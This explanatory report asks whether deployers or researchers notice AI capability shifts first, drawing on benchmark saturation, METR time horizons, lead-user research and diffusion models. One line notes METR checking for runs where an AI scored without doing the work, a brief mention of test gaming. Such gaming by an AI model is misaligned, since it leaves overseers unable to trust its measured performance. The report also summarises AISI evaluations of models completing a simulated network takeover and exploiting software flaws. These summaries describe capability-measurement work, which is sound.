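# Do deployers or researchers notice AI capability shifts first?

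## What a capability shift is and who could notice it

An AI capability shift is a change in what AI systems can do. Researchers notice shifts by testing new systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Programmers, companies and hobbyists notice them when AI succeeds at real work it used to fail at. Later, the change may show up in usage logs and in statistics on how many firms use AI. Anyone who wants to notice a shift early has to decide which of these people and figures to watch, and how far to trust each.

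The choice of source matters most to forecasters who think progress could speed up sharply. *Beyond benchmarks* (Mogensen and Stockton) summarises an interview with Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work by the early 2030s, and so looks for leading indicators, signs that appear before the main change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, people may come to harm in the meantime. An early source eases that dilemma if it is usually right, but makes it worse if it is usually wrong.

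### A threshold crossed, or a change of pace

Sometimes a system becomes useful at a task it could not do before. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one. Whether three successes in ten count as being able to do the task also depends on the consequences of failure, which may be minor for an attacker.

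A shift can also be a change in the rate of progress. AISI tracks the time horizon of AI systems on security tasks, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Two later models exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

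A single success can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but detecting a change of pace takes results from several successive models. The February estimate covered the period since late 2024. If it was right, the pace had been faster for about a year while the official figure was still 8 months.

Both forms depend on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can already do. In the system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model), Anthropic gives results for a task in which models speed up a piece of low-level code. The older Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. Mythos Preview reached a 399-fold speedup with the standard scaffold. So on this task, better tooling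 raised the speedup about as much as a new model did, and a user with good tooling could in principle find an ability that the testers had missed.

### From training to adoption

A shift passes through a chain of stages, and at each of them a different set of people can see it.

| Stage | What there is to see | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Test scores of unfinished versions | A small group at the company |
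| Internal use | The model at work on the staff's own tasks | Company staff |
| Testing | Results on benchmarks and specially built tasks | The company and the evaluators it invites |
| Release | Published scores and system cards | Anyone |
| First outside use | Successes and failures on real jobs | The first users, then whoever reads their reports |
| Usage logs | What people use the model for, and how often | The company that runs it, and others if it publishes |
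| Adoption statistics | The share of people or firms using AI | Anyone, usually months later |

The order is not strict. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between further training and tests until they are satisfied with the results. AISI got clearly better results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the version it first tested, with no new release in between.

Mythos Preview is a useful case because Anthropic gave dates for many of the steps from training to release. Early signs in training pointed to a very capable model and worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Company testers found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. METR, the research group Epoch AI and government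 bodies also tested it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The general public had no access to a model of this class until 9 June, when Anthropic released the next one as Fable 5, which was open to everyone and had safeguards against high-risk uses, and Mythos 5, which went to trusted partners with those safeguards lifted.

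### Deployers, researchers and people who are both

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for its own tasks. The EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which sets out the Act's definitions, excludes people who use AI in a "personal non-professional activity". This report includes them because a hobbyist programmer can discover a new ability as well as a bank can. A researcher is a person who builds, studies or evaluates AI systems.

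Researchers give a model a task to learn about the model, while deployers do so to get the task done. Many people do both. The 349 technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 about what AI tools did for their work included 71 researchers and another 129 academics and PhD students. Anthropic's own staff are an even clearer example. The company had to judge whether Mythos Preview could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It decided not, and the main reason it gave came from everyday use rather than a test score. Employees had been using the model in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them.

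Access to models divides these people more sharply than job titles do. Company researchers see a model from training onwards. Outside evaluators such as AISI and METR see what companies agree to show them, which can be a lot. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most academics get a model when it is released to the public. So do most lead users (people who already have needs that will later become widespread and who would benefit greatly from a solution), though a company may choose some of them as pilot users. Ordinary firms tend to adopt later, when a product fits their existing systems and someone has approved the budget.

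Some people can notice a shift without access to the models, because they receive other people's AI output. The volunteers and engineers who maintain open-source software get reports of security flaws from strangers, and many of those reports now come from AI tools. In February 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) described the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, as having mixed experiences with such tools, which produced a flood of poor reports but occasionally found a real flaw that other tools had missed. In April, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that poor reports had stopped being a problem in March. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman,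 quoted in Willison (2026), dated the change to about the same time: "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched."

The curl figures have an obvious confound, because the project had closed its bug-bounty programme on 1 February and changed reporting platforms in March, and either step could have put off people who sent in junk. However, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects reported the same trend when Stenberg polled them informally. People who had noticed something were presumably more likely to answer, but bounty rules at curl can't explain better reports at the Linux kernel. Reporters rarely named the model they had used, so maintainers could tell when reports improved but not whether the cause was a new model, better tooling, or more skilled people picking up models that were already on sale.

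### Noticing is not forecasting

Noticing a shift means recognising that something has already changed, while forecasting one means saying that something will change, and when. These are different skills, and they are checked differently. Later measurements of the same period can confirm a claim to have noticed a shift, but a forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. One question in METR's survey covered both current value and future value. The median respondent estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

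Noticing a capability shift is easy to confuse with forecasting one because trend lines are used for both. AISI warns that the curve it fits to past results is not a prediction. Anthropic found that its models' progress had sped up with Mythos Preview, but said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue. Forecasting also requires no access to a model. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Mogensen and Stockton describe, asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and experienced forecasters what AI will be doing in six months, a year and five years, and its members could forecast well without using a new system.

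Noticing a capability shift early can help forecast adoption. If programmers learn in March that a model can do a certain job, and adoption figures for that job move a year later, the programmers' March reports serve as a forecast for anyone who watches those figures.

### How early, and how often wrong

Lead time is the time from a source's first signal of a shift to a reference date, such as the date of a confirmed measurement. If users first describe a new ability on 1 May and a careful test confirms it on 1 June, the users' lead time is 31 days. A false alarm is a signal of a capability shift when none took place. Lead time and the number of false alarms mean little without each other. Someone who announces a breakthrough every week will signal every real one early, but will also raise many false alarms.

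Whether something was a false alarm depends on exactly what the person claimed. In the first weeks of internal use at Anthropic, several people said that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. As evidence that AI could now do research alone, these were false alarms. As evidence of a much better research assistant they were sound. (Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so nobody knows what people failed to notice in the same weeks.)

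Errors also come as bias, which consistently pushes estimates in one direction, and as noise, which scatters them in no particular direction. Software developers showed bias in an early-2025 METR experiment, where they overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. Anthropic's measure of its own acceleration shows noise. It divides the recent slope of an index, built from hundreds of benchmarks, by the earlier slope, and the result ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where the analysts split the line. Noise can make change harder to detect than bias does. If users always overrate AI by the same amount, a jump in their ratings is still evidence of a change, whereas a jump in a noisy series may be chance. But bias can also vary. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in its survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

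### When the clock starts

Moving a shared reference date does not change who came first, because it adds the same number of days to everyone's lead time. Choosing whether to count from internal use or public release can change the result, because company staff get models before the public does. Staff had Mythos Preview 42 days before its announcement and 105 days before the public could use a model of its class. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports a gap of six months for GPT-4. If the count starts at internal use, company staff will almost always come first because few others have the model, so the result measures access. If it starts at public release, what staff knew beforehand no longer counts, and the comparison is between people who got the model on the same day. That comes closer to measuring who is good at noticing, though it still favors evaluators who tested the model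 in advance and publish on release day. The fairest comparison would time each observer from the day they first had access.

Forecasters outside the companies can't use a private discovery until somebody publishes it. Cotra points out that companies choose when to announce benchmark scores, usually at a release, and suggests that they publish their best internal score on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. Without such a schedule, the staff's six weeks with Mythos Preview gave outsiders no lead time, leaks aside. Some models may never be released, and a measure of noticing time that starts at public release would leave them out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 AI researchers who gave clear answers about release, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected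 public release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by November 2026 people at the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models.

### The kinds of evidence

The available sources measure different things. Benchmarks measure performance on fixed tasks and are easy to repeat, but Bengio and colleagues find that they often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Researchers' opinions and forecasts measure informed belief. Early users' reports describe what a model did on real jobs that the users chose to write about. Randomised experiments, which give some people AI and withhold it from others, measure the difference AI makes to their work; METR rates them as carefully controlled but very expensive. Surveys cost little, but measure what people think that difference is. Usage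 logs record what people do with AI on a huge scale, but not who doesn't use it or whether the work was any good. Spending and adoption statistics count money and users, which depend on much more than capability. For example, according to Bengio and colleagues' figures from February 2026, over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

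## What research on lead users and the spread of innovations predicts

Companies that sell technology have to guess what customers will want in a few years, and marketing researchers have long studied which customers are worth asking. They favour lead users over both average customers and enthusiasts. Their work is the closest thing to a theory of who notices change first, but most of it concerns what people need rather than what a technology can do.

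### Why typical users are poor guides

Market research usually samples typical customers. In *Lead Users* (1986), Eric von Hippel of MIT's Sloan School of Management argued that this fails in fast-changing fields, because most potential users have no experience of the conditions in which they would use the new product. He gave the argument in more detail in *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988). It is hard for people to say whether they need a new kind of computer, because they have to work out which of their habits it would affect, invent uses that were impossible before, and judge whether those uses beat the alternatives. Camera owners comparing the models on sale before the Polaroid would probably not have mentioned instant developing, since no camera offered it.

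Von Hippel drew on problem-solving experiments that suggest experience makes people stick to what is familiar. In 1942 Luchins taught one group a complicated formula for measuring out water with jars, then gave that group and an untrained one problems that a simpler formula would also solve. In the trained group, 81% kept using the complicated formula, while nobody in the untrained group used it. Duncker found that people who had just seen a paper clip holding papers together were much less likely to think of bending it into a hook. He had only 14 subjects, but two larger replications found the same effect. The effect fades with time.

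Research laboratories have the same weakness. Allen and Marquis studied eight laboratories that bid for government research contracts. Bidders who had used only a suitable approach before were significantly more likely to propose a successful one than bidders who had used only unsuitable ones. So this work is not evidence that researchers see novelty more clearly than users do. The likely mistake with AI, in a bank or a laboratory, is that people who learned last year that models fail at a job don't try it again this year.

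Von Hippel proposed asking lead users instead, who he said could serve as a "need-forecasting laboratory" for market research. Lead users have a need months or years before most of the market, so they have experience that others lack. They also expect to benefit greatly from a solution, which gives them a reason to work on the problem, and some solve it before any manufacturer does. He thought typical customers were adequate for market research in slow-moving industries such as steel, where new products differed little from old ones.

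Lead users differ from early adopters, the people who take up a new product before most others. The research firm Escalent quotes von Hippel as placing lead users ahead of every category of adopter, because they exist before there is a commercial product to adopt. With AI, a biologist who has spent two years trying to automate a tedious analysis is a lead user, while someone who subscribes to every new chatbot on launch day is an early adopter who may have no pressing use for any of them.

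### Two tests of the theory

Urban and von Hippel (1986), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect a device's chips. They talked to the people firms named as their best experts and identified one important trend, toward packing chips and circuits more densely. They then surveyed 136 users about how dense their boards already were, how satisfied they were with commercial software, and whether they had built their own.

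Statistical clustering of the answers split the respondents into 38 lead users and 98 others. The lead users' boards had 7.1 layers on average, against 4.0 for the others. Lead users had also started using design software seven years earlier and were less satisfied with what they could buy. Among them, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the others. The specialist suppliers in this market were badly informed about what their own customers could already do. They had told the researchers that home-built systems would be rare because they cost so much to develop, but 23% of all the firms had one, and one firm had spent more than 25 person-years developing its system.

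Experts from five lead-user firms then specified an ideal system, using only features that at least one of them had already built. Urban and von Hippel sent descriptions of this system and two others to 173 users and got 71 usable replies. Of these, 78.6% ranked the lead users' system first, against 9.8% for the system they already had and 4.9% for the best one on sale. Respondents preferred it to the best commercial system even at twice the price. The third system was for laying out curved boards, which most users would have no use for. Only 6.5% chose it, so respondents were not simply choosing anything new.

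The new system was the first choice of 80.5% of ordinary users and 92.3% of lead users. The theory requires this similarity, since lead users' preferences can't forecast demand unless other users come to share them. But the researchers never asked ordinary users to design a rival system, so the test can't show that lead users had better ideas. Respondents also judged a one-page description rather than a working product.

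A study at the manufacturer 3M did include a comparison group. Von Hippel (2005) describes it in *Application*. He and colleagues led by Gary Lilien compared five funded product ideas from lead-user projects with 42 funded ideas from 3M's usual methods, all from the same five divisions and the same period. The lead-user teams looked for lead users in their target market and in other fields with a more extreme version of the same need. For example, aircraft needed antilock brakes before cars did because they are heavier and land at high speed. All five lead-user ideas led to major new product lines, compared with one of the other 42. Average sales in the fifth year were $146 million for the lead-user ideas and $18 million for the rest.

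Those sales figures are forecasts. The researchers checked earlier 3M forecasts against actual sales, found errors from 30% too high to 13% too low, and cut all the figures by 25% to be safe. An error of that size could not produce an eightfold gap. Still, 3M's past errors came mostly from forecasts for its usual kind of product, and the lead-user ideas were much more novel, so their forecasts could have been further off. 3M's estimates of the probability of success, 80% for lead-user ideas and 66% for the others, did not differ significantly. Mary Sonnack, one of the study's five authors, was a 3M scientist who had helped turn the search for lead users into a practical company process.

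Later work has mostly supported lead users as a source of ideas. Hoffman and colleagues had reported that lead users did less well than "emergent-nature consumers", who have a talent for imagining how an idea could succeed with the general public. But in *Comparing Lead Users to Emergent‐Nature Consumers as Sources of Innovation*, Hamdi-Kidar, Keinz and colleagues (2019) ran two idea competitions, one judged by a consumer crowd and the other by industry experts, and lead users produced the most commercially promising concepts in both. Their advantage may be narrower, though. *Virtual lead user communities* analysed lead users' online contributions to mobile service projects and found them well suited to developing new functions but less so to improving design and usability.

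Paulus (2025) notes in *Measuring Lead Userness* that researchers still don't agree on how to identify lead users reliably. If forecasters can identify them only after a trend has become obvious, the theory explains past trends but gives no early warning.

### Lead users and experts as judges

Having a good idea for a product takes a different skill from judging whether someone else's product will succeed, and noticing a capability shift is closer to judging. In *The roles of product lead-users and product experts in new product evaluation*, a longitudinal study, Ozer (2009) compared how accurately the two groups evaluated new products. Ozer found that their accuracy differed and concluded that companies and public agencies could make such evaluations significantly more accurate. A forecaster who pools the two groups' judgements loses that difference, so it is better to record them separately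 and score each against what happens.

Experts can forecast well. Åstebro and Koehler collected the outcomes of 559 new product ideas that experts at an assistance programme for inventors had assessed. The experts rated each idea on 37 attributes, combined the ratings by intuition, and accurately ranked the ideas by their chance of reaching the market. Ranking is easier than giving correct probabilities, though. An expert who thinks every idea is twice as likely to succeed as it is can still put them all in the right order. Similarly, an AI researcher could be right about which abilities will arrive first but wrong by years about when.

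*Clockspeed effectiveness of lead users and product experts* found that working with lead users sped up product development more than working with experts did. However, the study measured speed by respondents' own impressions, and fast development doesn't prove accurate judgement. Denker, in *The Crucial Role of Domain Knowledge in Evaluating Early-Stage New Product Ideas*, suggests why neither group should always judge better. Judging an early idea well takes knowledge of what consumers need and of what the available technology can and can't do. Lead users and experts inside a firm can each have both kinds of knowledge, so what evaluators know matters more than which group they belong to.

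### How far adoption can trail availability

The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book founded much of the research on how innovations spread, sorted people by when they adopt them. He called the first 2.5% innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the following 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards. The cut-offs come from a bell curve of adoption times, with early adopters falling between one and two standard deviations before the average person. The scheme doesn't explain why some people adopt before others, and because the percentages are the same for every innovation, they can't show how fast a particular one will spread.

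In 1969 Frank Bass supplied a model of the speed:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

Here t is the time since launch, N is the number of people who have adopted by then, and m is the number who ever will. The left side, dN/dt, is the rate of new adoptions. On the right, m − N is the number of eventual adopters who have not yet adopted, and the other bracket is the rate at which each of them adopts. That rate is a constant, p, plus q times N/m, the share who have already adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers people who adopt regardless of what others do, and the coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much the rate rises as others adopt.

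At launch N is zero, so adoption runs at pm per year. As N grows, imitation speeds adoption up, while the shrinking pool of people still to adopt slows it down. Multiplying out the brackets gives a yearly rate of pm + (q − p)N − qN²/m. If q is larger than p, this rate peaks when N = m(q − p)/2q, which happens ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch.

Forecasters often use p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 as typical values. With these values, q/p is about 12.7 and its natural logarithm is about 2.54. Dividing that by p + q, which is 0.41, gives 6.2 years. Both columns in the table are percentages of m.

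| Years since launch | Adopted so far | Rate of adoption per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 15% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 10.4% |
| 6.2 (peak) | 46% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 81% | 6.3% |

Rogers's innovators have all adopted within about nine months, and his early adopters within a little over three years. A statistician who waits for a tenth of the market to adopt will wait 2.3 years.

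In this example, the rate of adoption almost quadruples over ten years because people copy one another, even though the product never changes. A rising rate of adoption is therefore weak evidence that a technology has just improved. It is just as easy to miss a real improvement. If a product improves in year two, the extra adopters will be few at first, and they will add to a curve that was already rising.

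The 6.2 years is an illustration, not a forecast for AI. Doubling both p and q would halve the delay, and people can start using a chatbot much faster than a factory can replace its machines. Adoption can also be much slower than in the example. Edwin Mansfield, cited by von Hippel, studied the spread of 12 important innovations among coal, steel, brewing and railroad companies and found that three-quarters took more than 20 years to reach every major firm. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications and related the models' parameters to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method.

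The count also leaves out the time before launch. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that consumer durables such as household appliances spent a long time between development and launch. The longer that gap, the lower p was and the later sales peaked. If AI followed the same pattern, the models that companies held back longest would be the slowest to show up in adoption figures once released. But companies may hold back AI models for safety reasons that don't apply to appliances.

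Fitting the model to early data doesn't avoid the delay. *The Bass Model*, a technical note, explains that a standard method needs at least four observations of cumulative adoption, or four years of annual figures. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* tested that method on real and simulated data and found that its estimates were biased and changed systematically as later observations came in. AI adoption figures are therefore a poor first sign of a capability shift and are best used to check whether one has reached ordinary users.

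### Early buyers who signal failure

Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) found in *Harbingers of Failure* that watching the first buyers can mislead forecasters who do so because adoption statistics come too late. They studied more than ten million loyalty-card transactions by 127,925 customers of a large American convenience store chain between 2003 and 2005. The customers bought 8,809 new products, only 40% of which were still on sale three years after their introduction.

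The researchers used products from the first nine months to sort customers by the share of their new purchases that later failed. They then tested whether sales in the first 15 weeks predicted survival for about 2,950 products that came out afterwards. More sales in total meant a slightly better chance of survival, but the effect depended heavily on who was buying. Each purchase by a customer in the group with the worst record, whose past choices had failed more than two-thirds of the time, lowered a product's chance by 2.6 percentage points, while each purchase by the group with the best record raised it by 1.1 points.

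In the fitted model, a product with no sales has a 39.5% predicted chance of survival. With 100 sales, that chance falls to 0.7% if the worst group accounts for half of them and rises to 71.8% if the best group does. Anderson and colleagues called customers with a poor record "harbingers" of failure. Customers who had repeatedly bought the same failed products were even stronger harbingers than those who had bought them once.

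The gain was more modest when the researchers fitted the model on one set of products and used it to predict the success of a later set. Predicting that every product would fail was right 54.1% of the time. Adding total early sales raised that to 55.0%, and separating the buyers by track record raised it to 61.4%. The effect held up in many checks, including one with a different definition of success and one with customers in another region, where it was weaker. In *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, Simester, Tucker and Yang later found whole zip codes where households' adoption of a new product signals that it will fail.

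Harbingers also bought more existing products that few other people buy, so Anderson and colleagues suggest that their purchases are a bad sign because they have unusual tastes. If that is right, harbingers are not bad at noticing, and they may have judged correctly that the product suited them. This limits how far the study's result applies to AI, because a product can work well and still fail commercially. Someone who loves an AI tool that disappears within a year may have been right about what it could do. The study's method is more useful here than its result. Anyone tracking AI capabilities could record what each enthusiast has praised and give more weight to those whose past claims held up.

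Confidence is another poor guide. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who wrote a history of nuclear missile guidance, argued that uncertainty about a technology varies with distance from the place where knowledge about it is produced. Uncertainty is high among the producers of that knowledge, who know how unreliable some of the tests are. It drops among people who are committed to the technology and use it but do not produce the knowledge, and rises again among outsiders who distrust it or favour a rival. The trough is the dip in uncertainty among the middle group.

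MacKenzie presents the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, so it doesn't measure how deep the trough is. For AI, it suggests that committed deployers will sound more certain than evaluators. METR's survey, in which its own employees gave the lowest estimates of how much AI helped them, fits that pattern. But a confident programmer whose code now works may be right while a cautious evaluator is still arguing about the test. Differences in confidence between the two groups should count for little in a forecast, since they would exist even if both groups had seen the same evidence.

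### From needs to capabilities

Lead-user theory predicts that certain people will know early what others will later need. Concluding that deployers will know early what AI can do requires several further premises.

For this prediction to hold, lead users would have to be able to tell when the AI has done the job properly. Urban and von Hippel asked people which system they preferred, and people can hardly be wrong about their own preferences. Whether AI saves a programmer time is a question of fact, and the developers in METR's early-2025 experiment got it wrong about their own work. The assumption is safest where users can soon see whether the work succeeded. An engineer can test a circuit board, but a lawyer may not learn for years that an AI-drafted contract had a flaw.

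They would also need to have the technology as early as anyone else. In the circuit-board study this was hardly an issue, because most of the lead users had built their own systems. Nobody builds a frontier AI model at home. Companies make the models and use them first, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview, and users build only what goes around a model, such as prompts and tools. So the theory carries over best to elicitation, where outsiders have sometimes come first, as when players of a text game discovered step-by-step prompting. For an ability that appears during training, the theory gives no reason to expect outside users to beat company staff. (It may still explain which of the staff notice first, since some of them have pressing needs of their own.)

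For deployers to notice a shift first, it must also affect a task that somebody badly wants done. Users waiting for AI to manage a particular job will try each new model on it, which tests for the ability without effort from anyone else. Few honest users have a pressing need to take over a corporate network, so AISI had to build one and attack it. Lead-user theory gives no grounds for relying on deployers when an ability is dangerous, since the people who most need such an ability are the least likely to publish what they find.

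Von Hippel's definition of lead users requires that their needs later become general. One user's success with a model may not generalize, because the user may be unusually skilled or the task may have been easy. In either case, the success is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital or a law firm. Researchers can test this more easily, since they can run the same model on hundreds of tasks and count the failures. A deployer's report is stronger when people with different tasks and tools independently report the same thing.

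Finally, lead users have to share what they find before others can learn from it. Von Hippel found that they often do, at specialist events or on websites such as those where statisticians post tests they have written for the program Stata. A company that has found a profitable use for AI has less reason to share it. Public reports will therefore over-represent hobbyists and open-source programmers, and an ability that matters mainly to competing firms could go unreported for longer.

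Where these premises hold, the theory predicts that dissatisfied deployers will be more useful to watch than enthusiasts. The lead users in the circuit-board study were less satisfied with the products on sale than everyone else was. The AI counterpart would be a person with a hard, long-standing problem and a clear way of checking the answer, who has tried many models and found none good enough. That person's report that the latest model works is much better evidence of a shift than praise from someone who liked all the earlier ones.

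## Benchmarks and standard tests

Researchers give every new model the same problems and count how many it solves. A higher score usually means a better model, but scores change little when a benchmark is too hard or too easy for the models being tested.

### Why one benchmark is useful for so short a time

MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 covering subjects from history to genetics, has become saturated, meaning that the best systems score too near the top for anyone to tell them apart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be due to chance.

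The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, and the reason is easiest to see using odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians often assume that a given improvement in a model adds a fixed amount to its log-odds. Adding about 0.7 doubles the odds, but the effect on the score depends on where the model started. The last column of the table below gives the typical size of the random error in the gain if each model answers 200 questions.

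| Score before | Score after | Gain | Chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points | 4.9 points |
| 94% | 97% | 3 points | 2.1 points |

In the middle of the range, the gain is more than three times the chance error. At either end, it is barely larger than the chance error, so a researcher could easily miss it.

A benchmark can also produce a false alarm. If models start at 2% and their odds of answering correctly double every six months, their score rises 2 points in the first half-year and 17 in the sixth, although the pace of improvement is constant. Anyone watching only the score would think that progress had sped up and, a year or two later, that it had stalled.

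### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

A harder benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but on a new scale. Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025 as a successor to MMLU. The best score was 13.4% then and 44.7% by April 2026. Those figures alone don't show how a model that scores 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam compares with one that scored 90% on MMLU.

Models that have taken both tests provide the link. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

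score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50%. Suppose an old model and an intermediate one took an easy test, and the intermediate one and a new one took a hard test. A researcher can use the intermediate model's two scores to work out how much harder the second test is, and so compare the old and new models even though they share no test. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because only the difference between C and D matters, they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero.

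On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have gained about 0.55 a year. Because the method gives each model a single number, it can hide differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. If a model suddenly became good at one thing, such as attacking computer networks, its score might hardly change.

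The index is better suited to detecting a change in the general pace of progress. Ho and colleagues tested how well it does this by simulating benchmark results for a world in which progress suddenly sped up. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steep compared with the first. With realistic noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. In simulations without an acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

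By those numbers, an alarm is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely when progress had sped up as when it had not (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.38). In that case, an alarm should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of an acceleration from 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

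In the real data, the method put a breakpoint in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate is 1.95 times the old one, just short of the study's threshold of two.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids having to join separate tests by using one set of tasks that ranges from very easy to very hard. It measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, which gives the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR) describes the procedure, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds details about the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of the test.

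1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's value.
3. Staff give the AI tools, try out different set-ups on a small group of tasks, and then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger group. They check for runs in which the AI got the points without doing the work.
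4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate p, which METR (2026) writes as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

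The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work by itself, and AIs usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. It also doesn't show whether an AI can do a particular job. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first version of the test. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

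### What happens when the tasks run out

Lee lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the last figure. Saturation squeezes scores together on an ordinary benchmark, but on METR's it stretches the interval upwards, because an upper bound on a model's ability has to come from tasks the model fails, and a saturated benchmark has few of these.

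The hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. There are few of them, and their lengths are more often guesses than those of easier tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and the estimate is now about 12 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about 6 hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the ranking is more certain than the overlap suggests, but the size of the jump was very uncertain.

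When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Its test could therefore rank the model first but not measure how far ahead it was.

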